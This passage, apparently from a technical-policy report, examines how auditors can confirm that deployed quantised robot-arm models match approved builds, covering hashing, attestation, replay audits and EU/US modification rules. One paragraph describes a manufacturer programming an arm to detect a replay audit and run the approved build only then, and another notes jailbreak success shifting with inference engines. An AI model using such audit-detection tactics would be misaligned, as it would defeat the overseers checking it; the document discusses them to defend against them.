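Bukhari and colleagues compared four public releases of quantised VLA models with the papers behind them. HoloQ-VLA's paper describes quantising 414 layers of π0.5, but the release quantises only 252. QVLA's code uses a different measure from the paper's to estimate how sensitive the robot's actions are to rounding, and it does not reproduce the published results. ActQuant's model cards, the descriptions published with the files, name the wrong base checkpoint.

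ActQuant's full-precision release also comes from a different checkpoint than its quantised files, which could mislead even a careful auditor. On LIBERO-Goal, the full-precision release succeeded in 90.2 per cent of episodes and the four-bit version in 96.8 per cent. An auditor who compared them would conclude that quantisation had raised the success rate by 6.6 points. For their own comparison, Bukhari and colleagues built a separate full-precision file, which succeeded in 97.0 per cent of episodes.

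While building VLAQuantBench, Xu and colleagues found similar faults in their own software:

- They had left out the hooks, small pieces of code that round activations while the model runs, in OpenVLA-OFT's action head. Runs meant to round those activations left them alone, so the model seemed much more tolerant of quantisation than it was.
- Software for the π models carried out 50 actions before using a new image, instead of the intended 10, and success fell.
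- A different version of MuJoCo, the physics simulator that LIBERO uses, changed how objects settled at the start of a run. The same saved starting state therefore produced a slightly different scene.

None of these faults changes the weights. Counting the quantised weight layers would not have exposed the missing hooks, because the weights were quantised as planned. The simulator fault is outside the robot, but an auditor comparing new results with old ones could easily blame the model for it.

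Published descriptions often leave out the software that runs the model. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) cites a survey by Pape and colleagues of 9,018 papers whose researchers ran language models themselves. About 36 per cent of the papers that released no code named this software, the inference engine. The survey also found that switching only the engine changed the success rate of jailbreaks, attempts to get round a model's safety training, by 8.9 points.

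### Run records and audit trails

The easiest check is to read the run record, which describes the conditions that produced a result, such as the checkpoint, engine version, precision and hardware. An audit trail extends this record over the life of a deployment. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log of technical events, such as a change in the serving configuration, and human decisions, such as an approval or a waiver. Each entry gives the time and the person or system responsible.

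The log also makes tampering visible, because each entry contains a hash that depends on the one before:

hash of entry n = SHA-256(content of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If someone edits an earlier entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry, and an auditor who recomputes the chain will detect the change. But someone who controls the whole file could edit the entry and recompute every later hash. Ojewale and colleagues therefore suggest adding signatures or an outside timestamping service. A manufacturer could also send the latest hash to the auditor every week.

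For a robot arm, such a log could show who changed the execution horizon, when, and with whose approval. It can't show that the arm used the setting, because it contains only what people and software reported. If Xu and colleagues had logged the intended settings of their early runs, the log would have listed activation rounding that never took place. Ojewale and colleagues add that a trail records the order of events but not their causes. If an arm knocks over a jug two days after a statistics update, an engineer still has to work out whether the update caused the accident.

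### Hashes compared at start-up

A stronger check is for the serving code to hash each file as it loads and refuse to start if any hash differs from a signed manifest. Hashing the files on disk later is less safe, because a program that started before someone replaced the files may still be running the old ones.

Matching hashes prove that the program loaded the approved files, but not what it does with them. QuantVLA sets its activation scales from the first requests it receives and then keeps them. Two arms could load identical files but run with different scales because their first requests contained different images. The check also misses options that an integrator types at start-up, such as the metadata key, unless the software saves them to a file and hashes that too.

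The program that hashes the weights could also have been modified to load other weights and report the expected hash. To rule this out, the auditor needs evidence from something the program can't alter.

### Attestation and signed inference records

Hardware attestation gives an auditor evidence of what is running. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. When software loads there, the hardware measures it and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The auditor compares the measurement with an approved value.

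*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works when a model runs on a graphics processor (GPU). The main processor and the GPU each produce a signed report, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the reports pass. This also works on machines with several GPUs, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), published a few months earlier, lists them as unsupported.

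The measurement describes the software at launch. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out that attestation does not guarantee what the device computes afterwards. To address this, it describes proof of execution, in which the hardware also signs a statement that a particular function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a similar record for a language model. The software hashes the weights once at start-up, then signs a record that ties each output to those weights, the user's inputs and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). On a robot arm, this kind of record could tie each action chunk to one camera image, one instruction and one set of weights. It would cover the metadata key only if the unnormaliser also ran inside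 the protected area and the record included the key.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of protected GPU inference below 7 per cent for a language model with eight billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, cite an overhead of about 20 per cent. π0.5 has about 3.4 billion parameters, so the near-zero figure probably doesn't apply to it. On the robot computer that needed 186 milliseconds per call, an overhead of 7 to 20 per cent would add 13 to 37 milliseconds, or roughly one control step at worst. These percentages come from language models on data-centre hardware, so the overhead on the robot needs to be measured before anyone relies on this estimate.

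Attestation also depends on physical security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists attacks that extract secrets from a chip's power use or timing, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that cloud providers have to protect the hardware from physical attack. A robot arm in a factory has no such protection, and its owner, who may be the party under audit, can open the cabinet at any time.

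### Recomputing a sample of outputs

Guo and colleagues designed IMMACULATE to catch companies that sell access to one language model and secretly serve a cheaper one. It checks a small random sample of answers:

1. The provider publishes a hash that commits it to a full-precision model.
2. For each request, the server saves the scores from which it chose each token, and sends the user a commitment to them.
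3. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, receives the answers, and only then asks for proof.
4. The server reruns the request at full precision, keeps the same token choices, and proves how far the saved scores are from the recomputed ones.

The comparison must use the same token choices because a tiny rounding error can change one token and, as a result, all the tokens after it. With the choices fixed, an honest server's scores stay close to the full-precision ones. For Llama 3 70B, the distance from the full-precision scores exceeded 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for 0.017 per cent of tokens at 16 bits, 1.7 per cent at 8 bits, and 11 per cent when a much smaller Llama model was used instead.

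The method flagged 42 to 99 per cent of answers from substitute models, but only 1.3 to 10.3 per cent of answers from 8-bit copies. The low rate is tolerable because the auditor can check many answers. If the method flags 1 per cent of bad answers and the provider cheats on a tenth of requests, a 95 per cent chance of catching it requires

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000 requests

An honest provider loses at most 1 per cent of its throughput. Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, which is practical for a few thousand requests out of billions. Guo and colleagues saw no false alarms in their tests, and they estimate a rate below 1 in 100,000 requests by extrapolating from the most extreme honest answers. They say the method needs no trusted hardware, but their prototype runs the proofs in a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor.

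IMMACULATE assumes that the provider cheats to save money and does so on at least 10 per cent of requests. Robot faults don't follow that pattern. A fault that affects one call in a thousand would require about 300,000 proofs at the same detection rate. A wrong metadata key, however, affects nearly every call, so recomputing a few commands would expose it.

An auditor who can run the approved software doesn't need a cryptographic proof. Xu and colleagues saved the observations and random noise from 20 simulated π0.5 runs and fed them back to the full-precision model, which reproduced the recorded actions exactly. An auditor can therefore set a very small tolerance for differences between recorded and replayed actions, at least when the software and hardware haven't changed.

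### Checks tried on robots

Ojewale et al. and Guo et al. developed their methods for language models, and the attestation work described above concerns servers and small edge devices. The checks researchers have tried on real robots are simpler.

*Nautilus* (2026), a system that connects robot policies to benchmarks and real arms, compares a policy's declared interface with the robot's. It checks the names and data types of the observations, the shape of the action and the control mode. This could catch a mix-up between absolute and relative actions if the control mode is correct in both declarations. A wrong metadata key would pass, because the action would still be seven numbers in the same format.

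*Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) describes a way to hide a faint pattern in the random variation of a policy's movements. An auditor can detect the pattern from video or motion capture, so the method suits an auditor who can only watch the robot. It worked on simulated and real robots. The developer has to add the watermark in advance, which isn't necessary with a behavioural fingerprint. The watermark identifies where the policy came from, but not which statistics or execution horizon the arm uses.

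### An audit of one arm

Suppose an auditor has approved one arm, and the manufacturer claims a second arm runs the same build. During the original tests, the auditor saved 500 observations (images, instructions and joint readings), along with the random noise for each call, the normalised actions and the commands that reached the controller. The audit of the second arm has four steps.

The auditor starts by restarting the arm and comparing the hashes of everything it loads with the approved manifest. This catches replaced weights, a statistics file from another checkpoint, or a different version of the serving code.

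Next, with the motors off, the auditor feeds the 500 stored observations into the live software at the point where camera images normally enter, using the saved noise. At 186 milliseconds per call, this takes about a minute and a half. If the normalised actions already differ from the saved ones, the cause is in the image preparation, the instruction template, the rounding or the engine. Missing activation hooks would show up in this test.

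The auditor then compares the commands at the controller. If the normalised actions match but the commands are 0.5 cm on one arm and 2.5 cm on the other, the fault must be in a step after the model, and the most likely cause is a wrong metadata key.

The tolerance for this comparison should come from the approved arm. The auditor can replay the observations on it several times and accept differences no larger than those between the repeats. If the second arm has a different computer, rounding will add small differences. An average can hide how differences are distributed across frames. When Bukhari and colleagues compared a four-bit π0.5 with the official full-precision version on 16 frames, one bad frame raised the average error to 12.0 per cent, while the median was 2.0 per cent. The auditor should therefore check the error on the worst frame, measured in centimetres and degrees.

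The ActQuant results showed that small differences in commands don't guarantee equal performance, but performance can also be equal when the differences are large. Bukhari and colleagues found that errors on stored frames varied about 20-fold between generic quantisation methods that succeeded equally often. QuantVLA's commands on GR00T differed from the original's by 15 per cent, yet its LIBERO score barely changed. Replay is therefore seriously limited as a test of performance, but less so as a test of identity. If two arms are supposed to run the same build and their commands differ by 15 per cent in replay, they aren't running the same build, however often they succeed.

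Finally, the auditor turns the motors on, sends the hand to a set of known positions, and measures where it goes with an external instrument such as a motion-capture system. Suppose a technician has replaced the shoulder joint and set its zero mark 1 degree off. With the hand 70 cm from the joint, the position error is about

70 cm × sin(1°) ≈ 1.2 cm

A hash check can't detect a wrong zero mark in the arm's joints, because the files are correct. The replay can't detect it either, because it uses stored joint readings instead of live ones. The arm's display also shows the hand in the right place, because it relies on the same wrong zero mark. The auditor has to measure the hand's position as well as its displacement, because a 10 cm movement would end only about 2 millimetres from where it should relative to its starting point, an error that is easy to overlook.

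While the arm runs, the auditor can also compare a live camera image of a marked board with a reference image and log how many actions the arm executes before using a new prediction.

| Fault | First check to catch it | Why the earlier checks miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced weights or statistics file | Hashes | |
| Activation rounding left out by a start-up option | Normalised actions in the replay | The files are unchanged |
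| Wrong metadata key typed at start-up | Commands in the replay | The files and the model's output are unchanged |
| Controller reads the gripper value the wrong way round | Measured movement | The command is correct when it arrives |
| Joint zero mark off by 1 degree | Measured movement | The replay uses stored joint readings |
| Camera bolted on at the wrong angle | Live image of the board | The replay uses stored images |
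| 50 actions carried out instead of 10 | Log of live running | The predicted actions are the same |

This audit would catch most honest mistakes. A dishonest manufacturer could program the arm to detect a replay with the motors off and run the approved build only then. The auditor can counter this by adapting a method from IMMACULATE. The arm saves its inputs, noise and commands during ordinary work, and the auditor later picks a few at random and recomputes them with the approved software. Attestation would make the saved data harder to falsify.

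### Secrecy and cost

Manufacturers may refuse an audit to keep their weights and code private, but most of the checks above don't require disclosing either. The files stay on the arm, and the auditor sees only hashes, normalised actions and commands. Five hundred recorded predictions would be of little help to a competitor, since OpenVLA's developers needed 970,000 demonstrations to train their model. For the audit trail, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company publish signed pointers to its log entries, with artefact hashes and a few harmless details, and keep the rest private. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) uses attestation to let outsiders confirm, without seeing the model, that an approved system was launched.

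Secrecy is a bigger obstacle once a check fails. The replay can show that the two arms' normalised actions differ, but the auditor may need the code to find out why. Without it, the auditor can still withhold approval and leave the manufacturer to find the fault.

Hashing and replay take minutes and need no visit, so a company with 200 arms could run them after every update. Measuring movement requires instruments and a person on site, but new weights can't shift a joint's zero mark, so the company doesn't need to repeat the measurement every month.

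Attestation may require new hardware because, as Guo and colleagues note, only certain Nvidia GPUs support it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose going further by sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that verifies claims about how the chip is used. They admit that it is very difficult to ensure nobody swaps the chip out of a military system such as a drone. Robot arms have the same weakness, because an attested computer could sit in the cabinet and pass every check while another computer sends the commands. Comparing commands at the controller is an easy partial defence, because it tests whatever is connected.

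### Lost connections and remote models

A robot arm in a tunnel or a shielded workshop may be unable to reach a remote verifier. It can still compare its files with a signed manifest at start-up, using a public key stored on the arm, and upload its log later. But the manifest may be out of date. If an auditor withdraws approval while the arm is disconnected, the arm will keep running under the old manifest.

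An expiry date limits this problem. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could be made to stop working unless they receive a firmware update every three months or so. A robot should apply this rule only at start-up, because stopping in the middle of a task can itself be dangerous. The manufacturer must also choose how long the robot may work offline. A shorter period is safer but causes more interruptions.

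Models on remote servers are harder to audit. An auditor at the workbench can hash the software on the arm, but the weights may be in another building or belong to another company, which can replace them overnight. Running the model on site avoids this. In *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, a design proposal for language models, Vinjam and Narukulla (2025) argue that local models keep working when the vendor's service fails and let the customer decide when to update. However, an on-board computer is often slower than a remote one, and the longer delay may make the arm less safe.

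If the model stays remote, the best available arrangement is for the server to attest to its software and sign each action chunk, and for the arm to reject any chunk without a valid signature. If the provider does not agree to this, the auditor can replay stored observations over the live connection at unannounced times. Anthropic's routing fault at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests, so the chance that at least one of 500 independently routed requests went to the wrong server would have been 98 per cent. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so the auditor would need many separate connections to get near that figure.

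Replay can show only what the server was running at the time. If the provider won't sign its outputs or give notice of changes, the auditor can't tell which model will control the arm later. Approval would then have to rest on the limits that the arm's own controller enforces regardless of the commands it receives.

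## Which changes should require a new assessment

An auditor approves a robot arm that carries out 10 actions before it uses a new prediction. A month later, the integrator raises that number to 16. The auditor can detect the change by checking the arm against its manifest, but still has to decide whether the certificate holds. An arm with monthly updates would almost never be certified if every change ended the certificate, but if none did, the certificate would soon describe a version of the arm that is no longer in use.

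### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets them. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment even if it stays with the same user. If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications.

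The definition in Article 3(23) doesn't mention weights, so a changed setting can qualify. The Act's preamble gives a change of operating system as an example (European Commission, *Recital 128*). The preamble covers any change that "may affect" compliance, while the article requires an actual effect, so a new inference engine could meet the preamble's test and fail the article's. The article is binding, and the preamble only helps to interpret it.

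*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a case much like the metadata key. An HR department uses the vendor's own settings page to change how a recruitment system weighs candidates' scores and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The system's risks may have changed even though its code and training data have not. CERRE leaves open whether this is a substantial modification, which depends largely on what the provider covered in the first assessment. A robot maker that had assessed every key on a checkpoint's list could argue that it foresaw the choice. If it had not assessed them all, and an integrator's change was substantial, the integrator would become the provider of the modified system and take on the legal duties.

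As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification. Its draft guidelines from May cover which systems count as high-risk. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a law-firm summary, the draft guidelines treat several connected AI systems as one when their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. This is close to the whole-system view, but it doesn't settle when a change is substantial.

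For most robot arms, the Act's test will matter only indirectly. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July law amending the Act, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also moved machinery to a part of the Act where few provisions apply. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. The rules those requirements must reflect include the Act's rules on risk management, quality management and incident reporting, but not Article 43, which requires the new assessment. A surgical robot is a medical device, so the Act's test can still apply to it directly.

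The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems that are already on sale when the new dates arrive, unless their designs later change significantly. The exemption extends to new units of the same "type and model", so regulators, like auditors, will have to decide when two units are the same model. The preamble is little help, because one sentence keeps the exemption only while the design "remains unchanged" and a later one ends it only after a "significant change". Neither sentence makes clear whether settings are part of the design.

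The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and has its own definition, in Article 3(16). A physical or digital change is substantial if it meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes new protective measures necessary, either guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

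A changed setting could meet these conditions, but some dangerous changes would not. Suppose a longer execution horizon makes an arm too slow to avoid a worker's hand, and the integrator has to add a scanner and connect it to the safety controls. The change to the horizon is then substantial. A wrong metadata key may be just as dangerous, but correcting it requires no new guard, so on a literal reading that change does not qualify. The regulation partly makes up for this by requiring machinery to keep evidence of changes to its safety-relevant software and configuration.

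### Modified models in US law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified," but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a model meets that description.

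Developers therefore largely decide for themselves whether a changed setting counts as a substantial modification. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, so a developer could reasonably count a new harness as one. However, the law defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, which suggests that its drafters were thinking mainly of weights.

OpenVLA is far below the threshold in any case. Training the Llama 2 model inside it took roughly

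6 × 7 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens ≈ 8 × 10²² operations

or about a thousandth of the limit. SB 53 also only requires developers to publish, so no assessor has to approve the modified model.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates surgical robots but not factory arms. A manufacturer that changes an FDA-cleared device generally needs a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Changing a setting can have that effect, for instance if a higher alarm threshold makes a heart monitor miss an emergency. Since December 2022, manufacturers have also been able to submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

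### A change plan for a robot arm

FDA guidance from December 2024 divides such a plan into a description of the changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes have to be specific enough to test. A robot maker and an auditor could agree on something similar:

| Part of the plan | Example for one arm |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining on new demonstrations of the same tasks; an execution horizon of 5 to 10 actions |
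| Changes outside the plan | New tasks, another gripper, a higher speed cap |
| Test method | 1,470 task trials on the approved version and 1,470 on the new one; 300 trials of the new version with a moving dummy hand |
| Acceptance limits | Loss of success below 2 percentage points; no contact with the hand |
| Rollback | After any contact in use, stop the arm and restore the last approved weights, statistics and serving code together |

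Three hundred trials without contact show only that the contact rate is below about 1 per cent, so an auditor would probably want more trials or a force limit that makes contact harmless.

The manufacturer can also defeat the acceptance limits by trying often enough. Suppose a version that is just bad enough to fail has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is

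1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a stricter test after each failure, and the manufacturer should have to report the failures.

Permitted changes can also be combined, and six settings with two values each give 64 possible builds. Testing each setting separately is not enough. Two kinds of rounding each lowered π0.5's score by only a few points, but together they ruined its performance. The manufacturer therefore has to test the build it intends to release.

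Other machines may depend on the old behaviour too. CERRE gives the hypothetical example of a hospital where one AI system rates patients' surgical risk and another uses the rating to set its alarm thresholds. The first system's provider improves it under an approved plan, and the second system gets worse although nobody has changed it. In a factory, retraining one robot arm could change where it leaves parts for the next arm to pick up.

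The provider also has an incentive to write a broad plan, because changes covered by the plan can avoid a new assessment. An assessor should reject a plan that permits "retraining" without limits, since it would exempt almost every change.

### Compatibility checks before activation

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested a staged procedure of this kind on simulated robots. Their robots use replaceable software modules for skills such as grasping. Each new version of a module is only a candidate until it has passed four checks, even if only its configuration has changed:

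- Interface: can the rest of the software still call the module?
- Policy, which here means the robot's safety rules: do the existing rules cover everything the module might do?
- Behaviour: does the module succeed, retry and break rules about as often as the old version?
- Recovery: if the module fails, can the robot still stop safely or go back to the old version?

The software registers the candidate, applies the checks and tests it in isolation. It then runs the candidate in "shadow" mode, giving it the same inputs as the active version but no control over the robot. If the candidate passes, the software gives it control, monitors it and restores the old version if necessary.

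Qin and colleagues give the example of a grasping module whose new version succeeds more often but grips 40 per cent harder and skips an alignment check. Every action is within the force limit, so a filter on individual actions does not flag the change. Comparing the new version with the old one would reveal it.

The first experiment tested the initial checks on 42 candidates. The checks accepted all 18 harmless candidates and blocked 18 of the 24 that had deliberate faults. The six faulty candidates that passed had small faults just inside the thresholds, and the paper reports that later stages caught them.

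A second experiment compared three ways of handling upgrades over six rounds, repeated 15 times:

| Approach | Task success in the last round | Unsafe activations in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Never upgrade | 65.5% | 0% |
| Upgrade at once | 72.9% | 60% |
| Upgrade in stages | 67.4% | 0% |

An unsafe activation means that a new version went into use and led to unsafe behaviour. In Qin and colleagues' results, upgrading at once raised success by 7.4 points over never upgrading, while upgrading in stages raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. These figures don't support their conclusion that staged upgrades preserve most of the benefit. Success varied so much between runs, though, that the gap between the two methods could be due to chance (p = 0.094). The difference in safety is much clearer (p = 0.003).

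Another experiment suggests that the procedure may reject harmless candidates even more often. With the strictest settings, meant for robots that work near people, it blocked every faulty candidate but seems to have rejected 64 per cent of the harmless ones. The paper calls this figure a "false accept rate", which cannot be right if no faulty candidate got through, and its explanation of the figure refers to rejections. With the loosest settings, the figure was still 54 per cent.

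Shadow mode was worth having, because testing in isolation missed 40 per cent of the problems found across the two stages. Rollback worked in about 80 per cent of attempts, so a change plan that relies on it also needs another way to make the robot safe.

These results come from simulated tasks with faults the researchers designed, and real faults may be harder to spot. A VLA model is also a single network with no separate grasping module to replace, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. An engineer could still put the whole executable policy through the same stages. The interface check, like the interface comparison in *Nautilus*, would miss a wrong metadata key, but the behaviour check might catch it.

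### Certificates that an issuer can revoke

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a signed, machine-readable certificate for a whole deployment, including the model, its data, the actions it may take, human oversight, shutdown controls and the intended use. The certificate has an expiry date and contains a hash of the evidence behind it. A regulator or insurer can check whether it is still valid. The issuer can suspend or revoke it if a serious incident occurs, the evidence turns out to be wrong, regulators change their thresholds, or the system changes beyond its approved scope.

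Saparning reports no experiments, and his scoring rule needs revision. A deployment passes if the lowest of its five scores reaches a threshold. One of those scores is risk, which he defines as the probability and severity of harm, so a more dangerous system would pass more easily, which is presumably the opposite of what he intends.

Revocation is useful when an auditor discovers a defect in weights that many arms share. But it cannot replace a rule about changes, because someone still has to decide when a change goes beyond the approved scope. If revocation were automatic, an arm could lose its certificate because an urgent fix took it outside that scope, while the faulty arms kept theirs, at least until someone reported an incident.

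### Six changes to one arm

Suppose an auditor has approved one arm at an open bench, with 16-bit weights and an execution horizon of 10 actions. For each single change to this setup, the table shows whether each definition would still count the arm as running the same model, and what retest would make sense.

| Change | Same weights? | Same executable policy? | Same behaviour? | Same whole system? | Sensible retest |
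|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another metadata key | Yes | No | No, if the tests cover enough movements | No | Compare the statistics before the arm moves; if the new key is intended, repeat the task and hand trials |
| Four-bit weights | No | No | Depends on the tests | No | Replay, timing log, and trials on this arm with varied lighting and camera positions |
| Another engine | Yes | No, unless a tolerance covers the difference | Depends on the tests | No | Replay, timing log, and trials with reworded instructions and noisy images |
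| Execution horizon of 50 | Yes | No | Yes with still objects, no with a moving hand | No | Trials with a moving dummy hand |
| Replacement GPU | Yes | No, unless a tolerance covers the rounding | Probably | No | Replay and timing log; trials only if either is outside its limit |
| Retrained weights, indistinguishable test results | No | No | Yes | No | New task and hand trials, including conditions that the first tests left out |

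Someone who retests only when the saved weights change would retest after two of the six changes. They would not retest after the switch to a longer horizon, although π0.5 hit a moving hand in every trial when it carried out 50 actions between images.

Defining the deployed model as the executable policy or as the whole system gives nearly the same answers here because each change affects the software or the computer that runs it. The answers would differ if someone moved the arm from a warehouse to a kitchen without changing its manifest.

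Even when a change makes the arm a different model, how much to retest depends on what changed. A new GPU and retrained weights both produce a new build, but the GPU may need a few minutes of replay and a timing log, while the weights may need days of trials. CERRE notes that under EU product guidance, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a change doesn't affect, even after a substantial modification.

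Retrained weights are the hardest case for the behavioural view. If the arm harmed nobody in 1,470 trials, the auditor can rule out only harm rates above about 1 in 490. Retraining could have made a rarer harm more likely without changing the trial results. The auditor should ask what was new in the training data and test situations where it could affect the arm's behaviour, such as when the arm receives instructions similar to those in the new data.

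### Strict and lenient triggers

The best argument for a strict trigger is that people are bad at guessing which changes matter. Eight-bit activations barely affected π0.5 in simulation but nearly disabled OpenVLA-OFT. A rule that exempts "minor" changes relies on someone, usually the manufacturer, to guess correctly, as with the RXSWIN system for cars. A strict trigger is also easier to enforce, since an inspector only has to show that something on the manifest has changed.

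CERRE argues for more lenient triggers. It recommends that routine updates normally not count as substantial modifications, because providers might otherwise stop improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. To make the rule predictable, it suggests that the Commission publish lists of changes that do and do not qualify, as EU guidance on medical-device software already does. As a safeguard, it also suggests periodically checking whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes the CERRE paper. Such companies would gain from lenient triggers, although CERRE says they are not responsible for the paper's contents.

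Delay is a more serious objection to strict triggers when the change is a safety fix. Suppose 1,000 arms each do 100 tasks a day, and a software fault injures someone in 1 task in 100,000. That is one injury a day. If a fix is ready but reassessment takes 60 days, and the arms keep working, waiting leads to about 60 injuries. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

Releasing the fix at once is also risky. Suppose that it works with probability 1 − p, and otherwise contains a new fault that causes ten injuries a day. If nobody notices the new fault for 60 days, the expected number of injuries is

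p × 60 × 10 = 600p

Immediate release is then safer than waiting only if p is below 10 per cent. Now suppose monitoring catches the new fault within 3 days and the manufacturer goes back to the old version, with its old fault, for the remaining 57 days. The expected number becomes

p × (3 × 10 + 57 × 1) = 87p

which is below 60 as long as p is below about 69 per cent. Good monitoring therefore does a lot to justify releasing a fix early.

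The manufacturer can often avoid this choice by stopping the arms, or switching off the task that causes the injuries, until the assessment is finished. This costs money but injures nobody. It is a poor option for robots that people depend on, such as those that deliver medicine on a hospital ward at night.

A strict rule could therefore include an emergency route for urgent fixes. The manufacturer would release the fix under a temporary permit, monitor the arms closely and complete the assessment afterwards. Lowering a speed cap usually needs only a short check before release, whereas new weights need at least a replay and some trials. Because manufacturers might describe ordinary upgrades as urgent fixes, the permit should name the fault and expire after a fixed period. A manufacturer that hasn't finished the assessment by then would have to take the arms out of service.
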